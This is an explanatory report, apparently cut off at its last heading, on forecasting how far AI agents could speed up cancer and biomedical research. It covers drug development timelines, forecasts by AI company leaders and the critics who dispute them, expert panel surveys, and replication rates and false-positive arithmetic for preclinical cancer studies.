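# Forecasting when AI-driven research will speed up cancer and biomedical progress, and how the quality of biology's literature limits it

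## How a laboratory finding becomes a treatment, and what AI agents do along the way

Biomedical research, the study of how the body works and fails and of ways to prevent and treat disease, progresses slowly. A new drug typically takes about sixteen years to go from the start of discovery work to approval, and most candidates fail on the way. Leaders of AI companies have predicted that AI agents could make decades of progress in a few years. An AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as databases, code or laboratory robots. Many biologists and physicians expect less, because experiments and patients take time and because AI systems learn from an unreliable scientific literature. A forecast states such expectations as dates that people can later check, and it has to start from how a treatment is developed.

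### From a protein to an approved drug

Suppose a university group notices that an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, is overactive in some lung tumours. Cells with the overactive form keep dividing, but when the group removes the enzyme from cells in a dish, those cells stop dividing. The group publishes a paper. Nobody has a drug yet, only the hypothesis that blocking this enzyme in a patient would slow the tumour.

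Scientists at a company read the paper and must decide whether the enzyme is a good target, meaning a molecule in the body for a drug to act on. *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry*, a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, illustrates this step with an invented dataset of 10,000 people, half of them with lung cancer, and the activity of 20,000 genes in each. Researchers first use their knowledge of biology to cut the list to about 500 genes. A statistical model then gives each gene a weight according to how well its activity predicts the disease. A large weight shows only a correlation, so the researchers need experiments to learn whether the gene drives the cancer or merely accompanies it.

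If the evidence for the enzyme holds up, chemists screen thousands of compounds for any that change its activity. They rework the best few so that they bind more tightly, last longer in the blood and don't affect other proteins. Researchers then test the most promising ones for safety and effect in cells and animals. All the work on a possible treatment before anyone tests it in people is called preclinical research.

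Before the first patient takes the drug, the company sends its animal data, manufacturing details and study plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator. According to FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research for patients, reviewers have 30 days to allow the trial or put it on hold. In Phase 1, researchers look for the dose that the body tolerates. They often test drugs in healthy volunteers, but they test cancer drugs in people who have that cancer. Phase 2 adds safety data and helps researchers plan Phase 3, but it is too small to show whether the drug benefits patients. Researchers test that in Phase 3. If the results are good, the company applies for approval.

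| Stage | People taking part | Length of a study (FDA) | Average duration (ITIF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and preclinical research | none | – | 5 to 6 years |
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | several months | 2.3 years |
| Phase 2 | up to several hundred | several months to 2 years | 3.6 years |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 3.3 years |
| Regulatory review | none | – | 1.3 years |

The last four rows add up to 10.5 years. ITIF's averages for the first two phases are much longer than the FDA's study lengths, probably because the averages also include the time spent finding patients, analysing results and preparing the next trial. ITIF says recruitment alone can take up to a third of a trial. Better software might shorten these delays, but it can do little about the time patients take to respond to a drug or relapse, so a forecaster should treat the two separately.

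These averages describe only drugs that succeeded, and they vary with the sample. *Timelines of translational science* (McNamee, Walsh and Ledley, 2017) found a median of 8 years from first trial to approval, with a range of 4 to 20, for 138 drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2014.

The same study also measured the time to approval from a much earlier point, when the number of papers on a drug's target began to grow rapidly in PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature. For the 102 drugs where this growth followed a regular curve, the median time from that point to approval was 36 years. None of these drugs was approved before the growth in papers on its target had begun to level off, which took a median of 25 years. For cancer drugs approved between 1990 and 2006, *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation* gives an average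 of 41 years, of which trials and review took only about seven.

So the company in the example joins late, and a forecaster who treats sixteen years as the length of the whole process leaves out decades of basic research. That research is the longest stage and involves the fewest patients and regulators, which could be good news for AI, but writing papers faster would not by itself bring drugs forward. A count of papers measures how much attention a target received, and McNamee and colleagues caution that their data do not show that immature science causes drugs to fail.

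### Why one drug will not cure cancer

If the imagined drug works, it will help people whose tumours depend on the overactive enzyme. It will do little for anyone else, because cancer is "by no means a single disease with a single treatment", as The Christie hospital's patient guide *Types of cancer* puts it. The word covers many diseases in which cells grow uncontrollably and can spread. The US National Cancer Institute's *What Is Cancer?* counts more than 100 types, and Cancer Research UK's *What is cancer?* counts more than 200, presumably because it divides them more finely.

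Cancers of the same type also differ. According to the National Cancer Institute, each person's cancer has its own combination of genetic changes, and cells within one tumour can differ from each other and keep changing as it grows. A drug may therefore destroy most of a tumour but spare the cells that do not need the enzyme it blocks. A few drugs do work against a particular mutation wherever in the body the cancer began. Even so, progress comes as longer survival in one group of patients, then in another, rather than as a single cure on a single date.

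### What an AI agent does at each stage

*From Generative Molecular Design to Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* (Mastropietro and Bajorath, 2026) describes agents as systems that plan and execute multistep tasks with specific tools, increasingly without supervision. While a chatbot can answer a question about the enzyme, an agent with the goal of finding a drug against it would search the literature, write code to analyse gene data, run a program that predicts how molecules bind, and choose its next step from the results. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reports that companies say such systems can review literature, form hypotheses, conduct experiments and analyse data, with varying degrees of autonomy.

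In the example, an agent could start by reading the literature on lung tumours and proposing the enzyme as a target. Later it could suggest molecules and design the experiment to test them, including the choice of cells, doses and comparison. Robots sometimes do the physical work. *No. 033* of the newsletter The Hallway Track (Torres, 2026) describes an autonomous laboratory that ran DNA experiments on more than 20 types of instrument while people only restocked the chemicals. Often, though, people still do the lab work. *No. 027* (Torres, 2026) describes a search in which roughly 950 agents spent 21 hours going through a sequence database and found an unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria, after which human scientists did all the biochemistry. Once the measurements are in, an agent can analyse them and propose what to try next.

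During clinical trials, AI mostly helps with information. Language models can draft documents for regulators and compare patients' records with a trial's entry rules. ITIF cites one such matching system that cut screening time by more than 40 percent in testing. Researchers still have to give patients the drug and wait for the results.

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, divide a research project into nine tasks, from gathering existing knowledge to publication, and class only one, carrying out the experiment, as physical. They surveyed eight senior researchers, who attributed 73 percent of their projects' time to the other eight tasks. AI may not be able to shorten all of that time, because those tasks include ethics approval and journal review, where much of the time is spent waiting for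 other people. The experiment also takes a minimum amount of time, because cells, laboratory animals and tumours grow at their own rates. This minimum is incompressible time, which no intelligence or automation can shorten.

"AI" here also covers two different kinds of model. A general language model learns from varied text and can discuss the enzyme, summarise papers about it and write code. A specialised model learns from biological or chemical data. Protein language models train on sequences of amino acids, the units that make up proteins, and chemical language models train on molecules in written notation. AlphaFold2, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, but it cannot read a paper or plan a project. ITIF credits it with cutting the time needed to work out a protein's shape from months to minutes.

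Agents often combine general and specialized models. *Large Language Model Agent for Modular Task Execution in Drug Discovery* presents a system in which a general model plans and talks to the user, while separate programs generate molecules and predict their properties. Other developers build both abilities into one model, with mixed results so far. The Zitnik Lab (2026) at Harvard found that these combined models often don't use their biological inputs. A forecaster should therefore ask which kind of model produced a success. If a specialized model predicts protein structures accurately, that is weak evidence that a general model can pick the right target, and a general model's fluent literature review is no evidence that it can design a protein.

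### The loop from hypothesis to experiment and back

In drug discovery, researchers usually form a hypothesis, test it, revise it in light of the result and test again. The first molecule against the enzyme may work in a dish but fail in mice because the liver breaks it down too quickly. The chemists then change its structure and test the new version in a dish. How fast the researchers learn depends on how long each round takes and how much it reveals.

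*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a candidate solution with very little computation, often as soon as an AI system has produced it. The system can generate many candidates, discard the failures and learn from the rest, and this method has improved results on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question.

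To test the imagined drug, for example, chemists must make it, and a tumour in a mouse needs weeks to grow before anyone can see whether the drug shrinks it. Animals and batches of cells vary, so a single result may mislead. A failure is especially hard to interpret because the hypothesis may be wrong, the dose too low, or the cells contaminated. A thousand new ideas from an agent require a thousand experiments, unless someone can reliably discard most of the ideas first.

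Automated research so far reflects this difference. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, identified only nine systems that complete the loop from hypothesis to tested result. In seven of them, the result was checked mechanically or by running a program. Only one, a 2020 system for optimising materials, had been validated by physical experiments.

Biology is starting to catch up where it has quick tests. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), agents designed short strands of DNA that attach to chosen targets, and revised their designs over several rounds in a wet lab, where people or machines do physical experiments. When many strands also stuck to the wrong targets, the agents traced the fault in the sequencing data and switched to other families of structures. The result is evidence that agents can learn from experiments, but the researchers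 chose DNA strands because the test is fast and measures failures as well as successes. They note that most designed molecules are still slow and expensive to produce and test.

Even quick checks in biology are slow compared with testing software. The biologist Samuel Rodriques published a set of twelve hard problems for AI in September 2026, and by Torres's account chose them so that a standard laboratory could check an answer within days to weeks. In a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, summarised in Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), researchers in the US and UK reported that AI saved them about seven hours a week, and nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. *El Agente Fármaco* (2026), which presents an AI agent system for early drug discovery, expects the main bottlenecks to move towards preclinical and clinical evaluation and regulatory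 approval.

### Where published papers enter

Because experiments are so slow, an AI system depends heavily on what other people have already found, and it uses their papers in training, retrieval and testing.

Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts a very large body of text well. That text includes scientific papers, so if many of them repeat a claim about the enzyme, the model will tend to repeat it too, whether or not it is true. Gaps in the papers matter as much as errors. Hebenstreit and colleagues note that published papers commonly lack negative results and detailed descriptions of the data, so the training text may omit the compounds that failed.

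Retrieval happens after training, when somebody uses the system. The system searches for documents and reads them before it answers, so it can draw on papers published since it was trained. *A Process-Centric Survey of AI for Scientific Discovery Through the EXHYTE Framework* describes agents that turn one topic into several search queries, select the most relevant papers and check whether an idea is new. Being able to find a relevant paper doesn't mean an agent can judge whether the experiment in it was sound.

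Developers test a system by comparing its answers with an answer key. If the key comes from papers, it repeats any errors in them, and a system can be marked wrong for a correct answer. The system may also have seen the answers during training, a leak that Mastropietro and Bajorath want evaluators to control. One remedy is to build tests from laboratories' own records instead of papers. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) did this in *LabBench*, using 20 tasks that asked agents to choose the next experiment. The best agent met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. However, such a key records what one laboratory decided, and another good laboratory might have decided differently.

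### The questions a forecaster must answer

The order matters, because each answer limits the next.

1. What exactly is to happen, in which disease, and how will anyone be able to tell that it has?
2. How much of the published research behind that outcome is reliable?
3. How far do errors in the literature carry over into what AI systems conclude, and into the tests that measure them?
4. What have AI systems achieved so far in reviewing literature, designing proteins and running experiments, and how much of that applies to the chosen outcome?
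5. Can new experiments make up for a weak literature, and at what cost in time?
6. How long will the clinical trials take, and how likely is the treatment to fail in them?
7. Which parts of the remaining work can AI shorten, by how much, and what range of dates follows?

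## Choosing an outcome that can be checked

A forecaster has to choose one outcome first, and it should be one that a stranger could check on a given date. People who seem to disagree about AI and medicine are often forecasting different outcomes. For example, one may be predicting faster laboratory work and another fewer cancer deaths. Both could be right, because laboratories could work much faster for years before the death rate changed.

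### A ladder of outcomes

Most public claims concern one of five outcomes, each usually harder to reach than the one above it in the table.

| Outcome | Possible measure | What the measure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Faster laboratory tasks | Days per experiment, with and without AI | Whether the results lead to a drug |
| More drug candidates | New compounds entering Phase 1 | Whether they work in patients |
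| More approvals | New cancer drugs approved per year | How much they help |
| Fewer cancer deaths | Deaths per 100,000 people, adjusted for age | Whether new drugs are the reason |
| Most cancers curable | Long-term survival for each type of cancer | Whether survivors still need treatment |

Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that automated laboratories can shorten experiments from months to days. This claim belongs in the top row. It is easy to test and may well be true for some experiments, but only part of any gain carries through to the rows below. According to OpenAI's own paper on drug development, 7.9 percent of drugs that enter Phase 1 are eventually approved. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count of 117 treatments developed with the help of AI that had entered human trials. At the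 7.9 percent rate, about nine would reach patients.

An approval may not change much either, since many cancer drugs extend life by only a few months. Deaths can also fall without any new drug, for example because fewer people smoke.

### What the leaders of AI companies have forecast

The best-known forecast comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defined powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, can direct laboratory equipment and can run as millions of copies. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

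He estimates that there is about one major discovery a year in biology, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and that together these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. A few researchers make most of them, often several each, and often years after the discovery first became possible. He infers that the rate of discovery is limited by a shortage of talent, and that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He doubts that it could make them a hundred times as often, because some experiments have to be done in sequence. The inference from past delays is the weak point, because it is hard to tell in hindsight whether a discovery was delayed by a lack of talent or by inadequate data or instruments.

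Amodei's figure for cancer can be checked, whereas "years of progress" can't be counted, because nobody will ever know what biologists would have achieved by 2100 without AI. He thinks reductions of 95 percent or more in both cancer deaths and new cases are possible, though he expects that some rare cancers may persist. He supports this with the trend in death rates, which have fallen by about 2 percent a year for decades. After *n* years at that pace, the death rate would be 0.98ⁿ times today's, which is a fall of 64 percent after 50 years, 87 percent after 100 and 95 percent after about 148. So even if AI did compress a century into a decade, medicine would have to improve on the trend to reach 95 percent. Amodei may expect that improvement to come from drugs that stop tumours at an early stage.

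His later statements differ in strength. In August 2026 he called the promise that AI will cure cancer "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and admitted that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises, Transformer reported. He was judging the record so far and did not withdraw the forecast. By September he was predicting that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*).

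On 10 November 2026 Anthropic released a video for investors ahead of its stock market listing. In it, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (Constantin, 2026, *Doctors push back on Amodei’s claim AI will end cancer*). This is a much stronger claim than the one in the essay. The deadline is now November 2036, counting from the video's release, and "relics of the past" leaves little room for cancers that persist. In a letter to the same investors, Anthropic's founders wrote more cautiously that AI would speed up medicine and "potentially" cure these diseases. The essay is better for testing Amodei's reasoning, because the video is marketing and contains almost no argument.

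Other leaders have been vaguer. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that "one day maybe we can cure all disease with the help of AI", as Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) quote in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. His statement gives no date or measure, so it can't be proved wrong. In September 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "maybe with 10GW of compute" AI could work out how to cure cancer. He named an amount of electrical power, ten gigawatts, instead of a year. By Transformer's estimate, the world's AI data centres already use about 30 gigawatts, so his condition has been met without a cure for cancer, unless he meant the power used by a single company or system.

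### What the critics dispute

The investor video drew replies within hours. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, said that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years was impossible. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) collects further replies from social media. The cardiologist Eric Topol also called the goal impossible, though he said he was very optimistic about what AI can do for health. Dave Ricks, head of the drug company Eli Lilly, thought it "not likely" and expected steady, incremental progress, with randomised trials in people as the slowest part. Stephen Davis, a cancer biologist in the drug industry, dismissed the claim outright. These posts are only a sentence or two long, so they are better evidence of the critics' opinions than of their reasons.

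Most of the critics reject the bottom row of the table and accept some of the rows above it. Ricks is excited about AI in his industry. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a company that develops cancer treatments tailored to individual patients, thinks it is realistic to turn advanced cancer into a chronic disease, as HIV now is for many people. That would greatly reduce deaths without curing most patients. Eric Kelsic of the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics told Transformer that AI will not cure cancer but will be a critical part of how people cure it.

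The two sides disagree about how long it takes to prove that a treatment works. Kirchuk points out that a drug entering trials today would reach patients in the 2030s. Amodei argues that very effective drugs move much faster and could take about a year from start to finish. His example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators cleared in nine months. He also wants regulators to change their rules. This disagreement accounts for most of the gap between "within a decade" and "impossible". Someone who expects AI to produce excellent drug candidates by 2030 can still doubt that many will have passed trials by 2036.

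### What a panel of experts expects

Company leaders and their critics rarely attach probabilities to their claims. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) was set up to collect probabilities every month. Murphy and colleagues report that it consists of 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and AI policy. Members of the public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, answer the same questions.

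In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated what share of sales of recently approved US drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs. The median expert expected 1.6 percent in 2027, 5 percent in 2030 and 25 percent in 2040. The top quarter of experts expected at least 50 percent in 2040, and the bottom quarter expected 10 percent or less. The median superforecaster expected 45 percent, and the median member of the public expected 15 percent.

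These figures measure medical progress less well than they seem to. If every drug company uses AI by 2040, the share could approach 100 percent without any additional drugs. A few very profitable drugs could also change it substantially. Under the question's definition, a drug was AI-discovered if its developers had used AI methods available after 2022, but some panelists were still unsure whether older machine-learning methods qualified. FDA approval records won't settle the matter, because they don't show whether AI helped discover a drug, as IntuitionLabs notes. Also, none of the panel's four expert groups consists of biologists or physicians.

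A later survey, held between 16 June and 7 July 2026, came closer to health itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives these median expert forecasts:

| Outcome | Latest figure | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
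| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |

These are conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if AI progress by 2030 is slow or if it is rapid. If the condition isn't met, the forecast is neither right nor wrong. The difference between the two columns, about 1.1 million deaths a year in 2050, is the panel's estimate of the effect of rapid rather than slow AI progress. Many panelists doubted that AI-discovered treatments would account for much of this difference in the near term, because they blamed poverty and weak health systems for most of the deaths. Some expected AI to help by reducing poverty.

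A forecaster can combine conditional forecasts into a single expected value by multiplying each by the probability of its condition and adding the results. Someone who gave slow and rapid progress equal chances, and ruled out anything in between, would expect about 1.1 million deaths a year (0.5 × 1.65 million + 0.5 × 0.5 million).

LEAP does not supply those probabilities. Its experts estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of the world in 2030. Murphy and colleagues first reported the average answer, 23 percent, as the chance of rapid progress by 2030, but *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that these are different quantities. An average of 23 percent could mean that every expert expects a minority of the panel to choose "rapid" whatever happens, or that they see a 23 percent chance of the whole panel choosing it.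 Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the corrected wording.

Amodei's essay is also a conditional forecast, and the panel expects a much longer wait before its condition is met. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If they do agree by then, the median expert expected it in 2050. The survey defined it as AI that outperforms 90 percent of professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost, which is a lower bar than Amodei's powerful AI. Someone who accepts both the panel's date and Amodei's estimate of 5 to 10 years from then would expect the compressed century of biology to end between 2055 and 2060.

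But one result in the same survey suggests that the panel underestimates AI. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 percent success. One model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. This is a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but not shorter trials, because software tasks involve no cells or patients.

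### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, then director of the US National Cancer Institute, set the goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. The drug imatinib, approved in 2001, had given some reason for optimism by turning one form of leukaemia from a fatal disease into one that most patients could live with for many years. Similar drugs did much less against most other cancers, which do not depend on a single faulty protein in the same way. In 2015 about 596,000 Americans died of cancer, up from about 557,000 in 2003.

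How bad that looks depends on the measure. The US population had grown and aged, and the age-adjusted death rate had fallen by about a sixth. Von Eschenbach's goal failed by either measure, but a more modest forecast of falling death rates would have been right. He had also taken one success in leukaemia as a sign of what was coming for cancer in general. Amodei takes a similar risk when he cites CAR-T, a treatment that uses modified immune cells and has largely cured some leukaemias.

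IBM's Watson for Oncology failed for another reason. After its Watson computer won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, IBM worked with the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre in New York on a system to recommend cancer treatments. Several hospitals then measured how often its recommendations matched those of their own doctors. In one Indian study of breast cancer, they matched 93 percent of the time. But a system that matched doctors perfectly would also repeat all their mistakes, and no trial showed that patients lived longer because of Watson. In 2018 the news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations and attributed them partly to training on a small number of invented patients. A separate Watson project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas cost about 62 million dollars and ended without being used to treat patients. IBM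 sold much of its health data business in 2022.

Companies and commentators mistook fast design of AI-discovered drugs for fast progress overall. In 2020 the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner announced the first trial of a drug designed with AI, for obsessive-compulsive disorder. They said they had found the molecule in less than a year instead of the usual four or more. The partner dropped the drug after Phase 1. IntuitionLabs cites a 2024 analysis by Boston Consulting Group in which 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in Phase 1 but only about 40 percent did in Phase 2, which is close to the industry's usual rate. AI may therefore help chemists make safer molecules without helping them much in choosing targets, although too few such drugs have got far enough in trials to be sure. According to Transformer, no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached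 the market as of August 2026.

Hassabis has made one prediction in this field that is easy to check against public trial registries. In January 2025 he said he hoped Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he also leads, would have its own AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. He later moved the date to the end of 2026.

### Turning a slogan into three questions

"AI will cure cancer within a decade" does not specify which cancers, which patients or what counts as a cure. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus avoid this problem by publishing resolution criteria, the rules for deciding the answer, before anyone makes a forecast. Three questions with such rules could replace the slogan:

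| Outcome | Question | Source | Answer available |
|---|---|---|---|
| More approvals | Will the FDA approve at least twice as many new cancer treatments in 2032–2036 as in 2021–2025? | The FDA's yearly lists of new drugs and biological products | Early 2037 |
| Fewer deaths | Will the US cancer death rate, adjusted for age, be at least 50 percent lower in 2036 than in 2024? | Death records of the National Center for Health Statistics | About the end of 2037 |
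| Most cancers curable | For at least six of the ten cancers that killed the most Americans in 2024, will five-year survival be 90 percent or higher among patients diagnosed in 2031 whose cancer had already spread? | The National Cancer Institute's cancer registries | About 2039 |

The thresholds are a matter of judgement, but they should be set beyond what the existing trend would reach. If the death rate keeps falling by 2 percent a year, it will be about 22 percent lower in 2036 than in 2024 with no extra help from AI, so asking only whether the rate will fall would be almost worthless. Halving the rate in those twelve years requires a fall of about 5.6 percent a year, nearly three times the recent pace. A 95 percent cut requires about 22 percent a year.

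The question about cures includes only patients whose cancer had already spread, because earlier diagnosis can raise measured survival without helping anyone live longer. Suppose a woman would die of a tumour in 2036 whatever her doctors did. If they find it in 2033, she survives three years after diagnosis. If a new scan finds it in 2030, she survives six and counts as a five-year survivor, though she dies on the same day. The five-year wait also means that, for patients diagnosed in 2031 to be alive in 2036, most of the new treatments would have to reach them by about 2031 or soon after.

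Kirchuk expects a future in which people stay alive on continuous treatment, but five-year survival cannot distinguish them from people who are cured. Ten-year survival would distinguish the two groups better, but the answer would come five years later. A count of approvals should include cell and gene therapies, which the FDA lists separately from ordinary drugs, and leave out older drugs approved for a new use.

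None of the three questions mentions AI, because counting deaths is much easier than establishing what prevented them. To estimate AI's contribution, a forecaster can answer each question twice, as the LEAP panel did, once assuming slow AI progress and once assuming rapid progress. Each answer should be a probability. Amodei's investor video implies a high probability of cures, and Topol's "impossible" implies one close to zero. Ricks's "steady and incremental" progress also suggests a low probability of cures, but is compatible with a fairly high probability that approvals will double.

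## Estimating how much of the biomedical literature is reliable

New cancer drugs start from published findings, so a forecaster needs to know how many of those findings would replicate, meaning that another laboratory would get the same result if it repeated the experiment. Nobody has measured the replication rate for biomedicine as a whole, but several groups have repeated samples of experiments, and a simple calculation gives the number of false results to expect. Both the repeated experiments and the calculation suggest that striking new findings often don't hold up, though the rate depends on the field and on what counts as a successful replication.

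### What happened when laboratories repeated the work

| Project | What the researchers repeated | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Amgen, decade to 2012 | Findings of 53 "landmark" cancer papers | 11 percent |
| Bayer, four years to 2011 | Published findings behind 67 company projects, 47 of them on cancer | 20 to 25 percent |
| Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, 2013–2020 | 50 experiments from 23 influential papers | 46 percent |
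| Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, 2025 | Experiments from Brazilian papers, using three common methods | 20 to 44 percent |

The lowest figure comes from the biotechnology company Amgen, whose scientists tried to confirm the findings of 53 papers before building research programmes on them and succeeded with six (Begley and Ellis, 2012, *Raise standards for preclinical cancer research*). When they couldn't reproduce a result, they contacted the original authors, exchanged materials and occasionally repeated the experiment in the original laboratory. However, they had deliberately picked papers that described something completely new, and they tested the findings in additional models, which is harder than repeating one experiment. Amgen did not say which papers had failed, so outsiders can't check the count. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) misquotes the result as 11 of 53 papers,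 apparently mistaking the 11% success rate for a count, which nearly doubles the rate.

Bayer's scientists reviewed 67 of the company's early-stage projects. In almost two-thirds of them, the company's data disagreed with the published data badly enough to delay the project considerably or, more often, to end it. Findings were no more likely to hold up if they came from prestigious journals or if several independent groups had published them. This suggests that filtering the literature by reputation would not help much, although the sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

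*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which published all the kinds of information that the companies had kept private. Outside experts reviewed each plan before the work began, and contract laboratories and university facilities did most of the experiments. Many experiments measured more than one effect, such as whether a treatment shrank tumours and whether it prolonged survival, so the 50 experiments produced 158 effects to compare.

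How many of these replicated depends on the test used to judge replication. The next table covers positive effects, where the original paper reported that something happened and gave numbers for it.

| Test of success | Positive effects that passed |
|---|---|
| Same direction as the original | 79 percent |
| Original and new data together are statistically significant | 62 percent |
| Same direction and statistically significant | 43 percent |
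| Original effect size lies within the replication's margin of error | 18 percent |
| Passed at least three of five tests | 40 percent |

Chance alone would give 50 percent in the first row, so that result is less reassuring than it looks. Errington and colleagues would have expected about 87 percent, rather than 43 percent, if the original results had been accurate. The project's overall figure of 46 percent also includes null effects, where the original experiments found no difference. By the same three-out-of-five rule, 80 percent of those replicated.

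Most effects were also much weaker when the experiments were repeated. Errington and colleagues measured effect size, the difference between two groups, in standard deviations, which describe how much individual measurements vary. The median positive effect fell from 2.96 to 0.43, a drop of 85 percent. Some shrinkage is normal when people pick experiments for their striking results, because such results are often partly due to luck that is unlikely to recur. But a company that trusted the original figure would have expected about seven times the effect it was likely to see.

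In animal experiments, only 3 of 25 positive effects were significant and in the same direction when replicated, compared with 39 of 72 in experiments without animals. Errington and colleagues attribute this mainly to smaller original effects rather than to the use of animals. None of the original reports on animals mentioned blinding, the practice of keeping the people who measure the tumours from knowing which animals received the treatment. The low replication rate in animals is one of the project's most worrying results for a forecaster, because companies rely on animal data when they decide whether to begin trials in people.

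All three projects chose papers that had attracted attention. The Brazilian team instead drew experiments at random from papers that used a cell survival test, a gene activity measurement or a maze test of anxiety in rodents. According to eLife's *Reproducibility* (2025), 15 to 45 percent of the experiments replicated in the first analysis, depending on the criterion. The team later revised this range to 20 to 44 percent. Ordinary papers therefore seem no more reliable than well-known ones, at least in Brazil and for these methods.

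Szabo (2026) writes in *How to build reproducibility into scientific publishing* that large preclinical replication efforts have reported failure rates of 80 percent or more. That range matches Amgen's result and the results of other projects under their strictest criteria, but it is too pessimistic for the two open projects, the only ones whose data outsiders can examine.

### How many positive results should be true

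Even if every scientist were honest and competent, many positive results would be false. The expected share of positive results that are false depends on three numbers. The prior is the share of tested hypotheses that are true. Power is the probability that an experiment detects a real effect. The significance threshold, usually 5 percent, is the probability that an experiment gives a positive result when there is no effect.

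Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 1 in 10 is true. With 80 percent power, they detect 80 of the 100 true ones. They also get false positives from 5 percent of the 900 false ones, which makes 45. Of the 125 positive results, 80 are true, or 64 percent. If power is only 30 percent, they detect 30 true effects but still get 45 false positives, so only 40 percent of the positive results are true. In general:

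share of positive results that are true = (prior × power) ÷ (prior × power + (1 − prior) × threshold)

| Prior | 80 percent power | 30 percent power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 25 percent | 11 percent |
| 1 in 10 | 64 percent | 40 percent |
| 1 in 4 | 84 percent | 67 percent |

Nobody knows the prior probability that a hypothesis tested in biomedical research is true. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, expect it to be very low in Alzheimer's disease, where researchers have few well-developed ideas about causes, and higher in haemophilia, where they understand the causes well. A forecaster who uses the same prior for every disease will be too optimistic about those whose causes are poorly understood.

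Power is easier to judge, and small experiments often have less of it than researchers believe. The median sample size for the original effects in the cancer project was eight. Eight samples split into two equal groups would give more than 90 percent power to detect a true effect of 2.96 standard deviations, but less than 10 percent power to detect one of 0.43.

The formula's most serious omission is that researchers can try more than one analysis. Suppose someone runs twenty independent analyses on data that contain no real effect and reports whichever pass the 5 percent threshold. The chance that at least one will pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or nearly two in three. Now suppose that such practices cause a fifth of the results that should have been negative to be published as positive. In the example with 80 percent power, the true positives rise from 80 to 84 and the false ones from 45 to 216, so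 the share of positive results that are true falls from 64 to 28 percent.

Repeated tests make published claims more reliable. If a paper needed two independent positive experiments, 64 true hypotheses and only about two false ones would pass both, so 97 percent of the published claims would be true. In practice, one laboratory usually runs both experiments with the same cells and chemicals, so any fault in those affects both results.

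A stricter significance threshold would also help. At 0.5 percent instead of 5 percent, the share of true positives in the first example would be 95 percent. But each experiment would need about 70 percent more samples to keep the same power. Kane and Kimmelman point out that laboratories would then test fewer hypotheses and might miss good treatments.

The formula also treats every hypothesis as either true or false, but the cancer project often found effects that were in the reported direction and much smaller than reported. The formula also assumes that the scientists measured what they thought they were measuring.

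### What papers leave out

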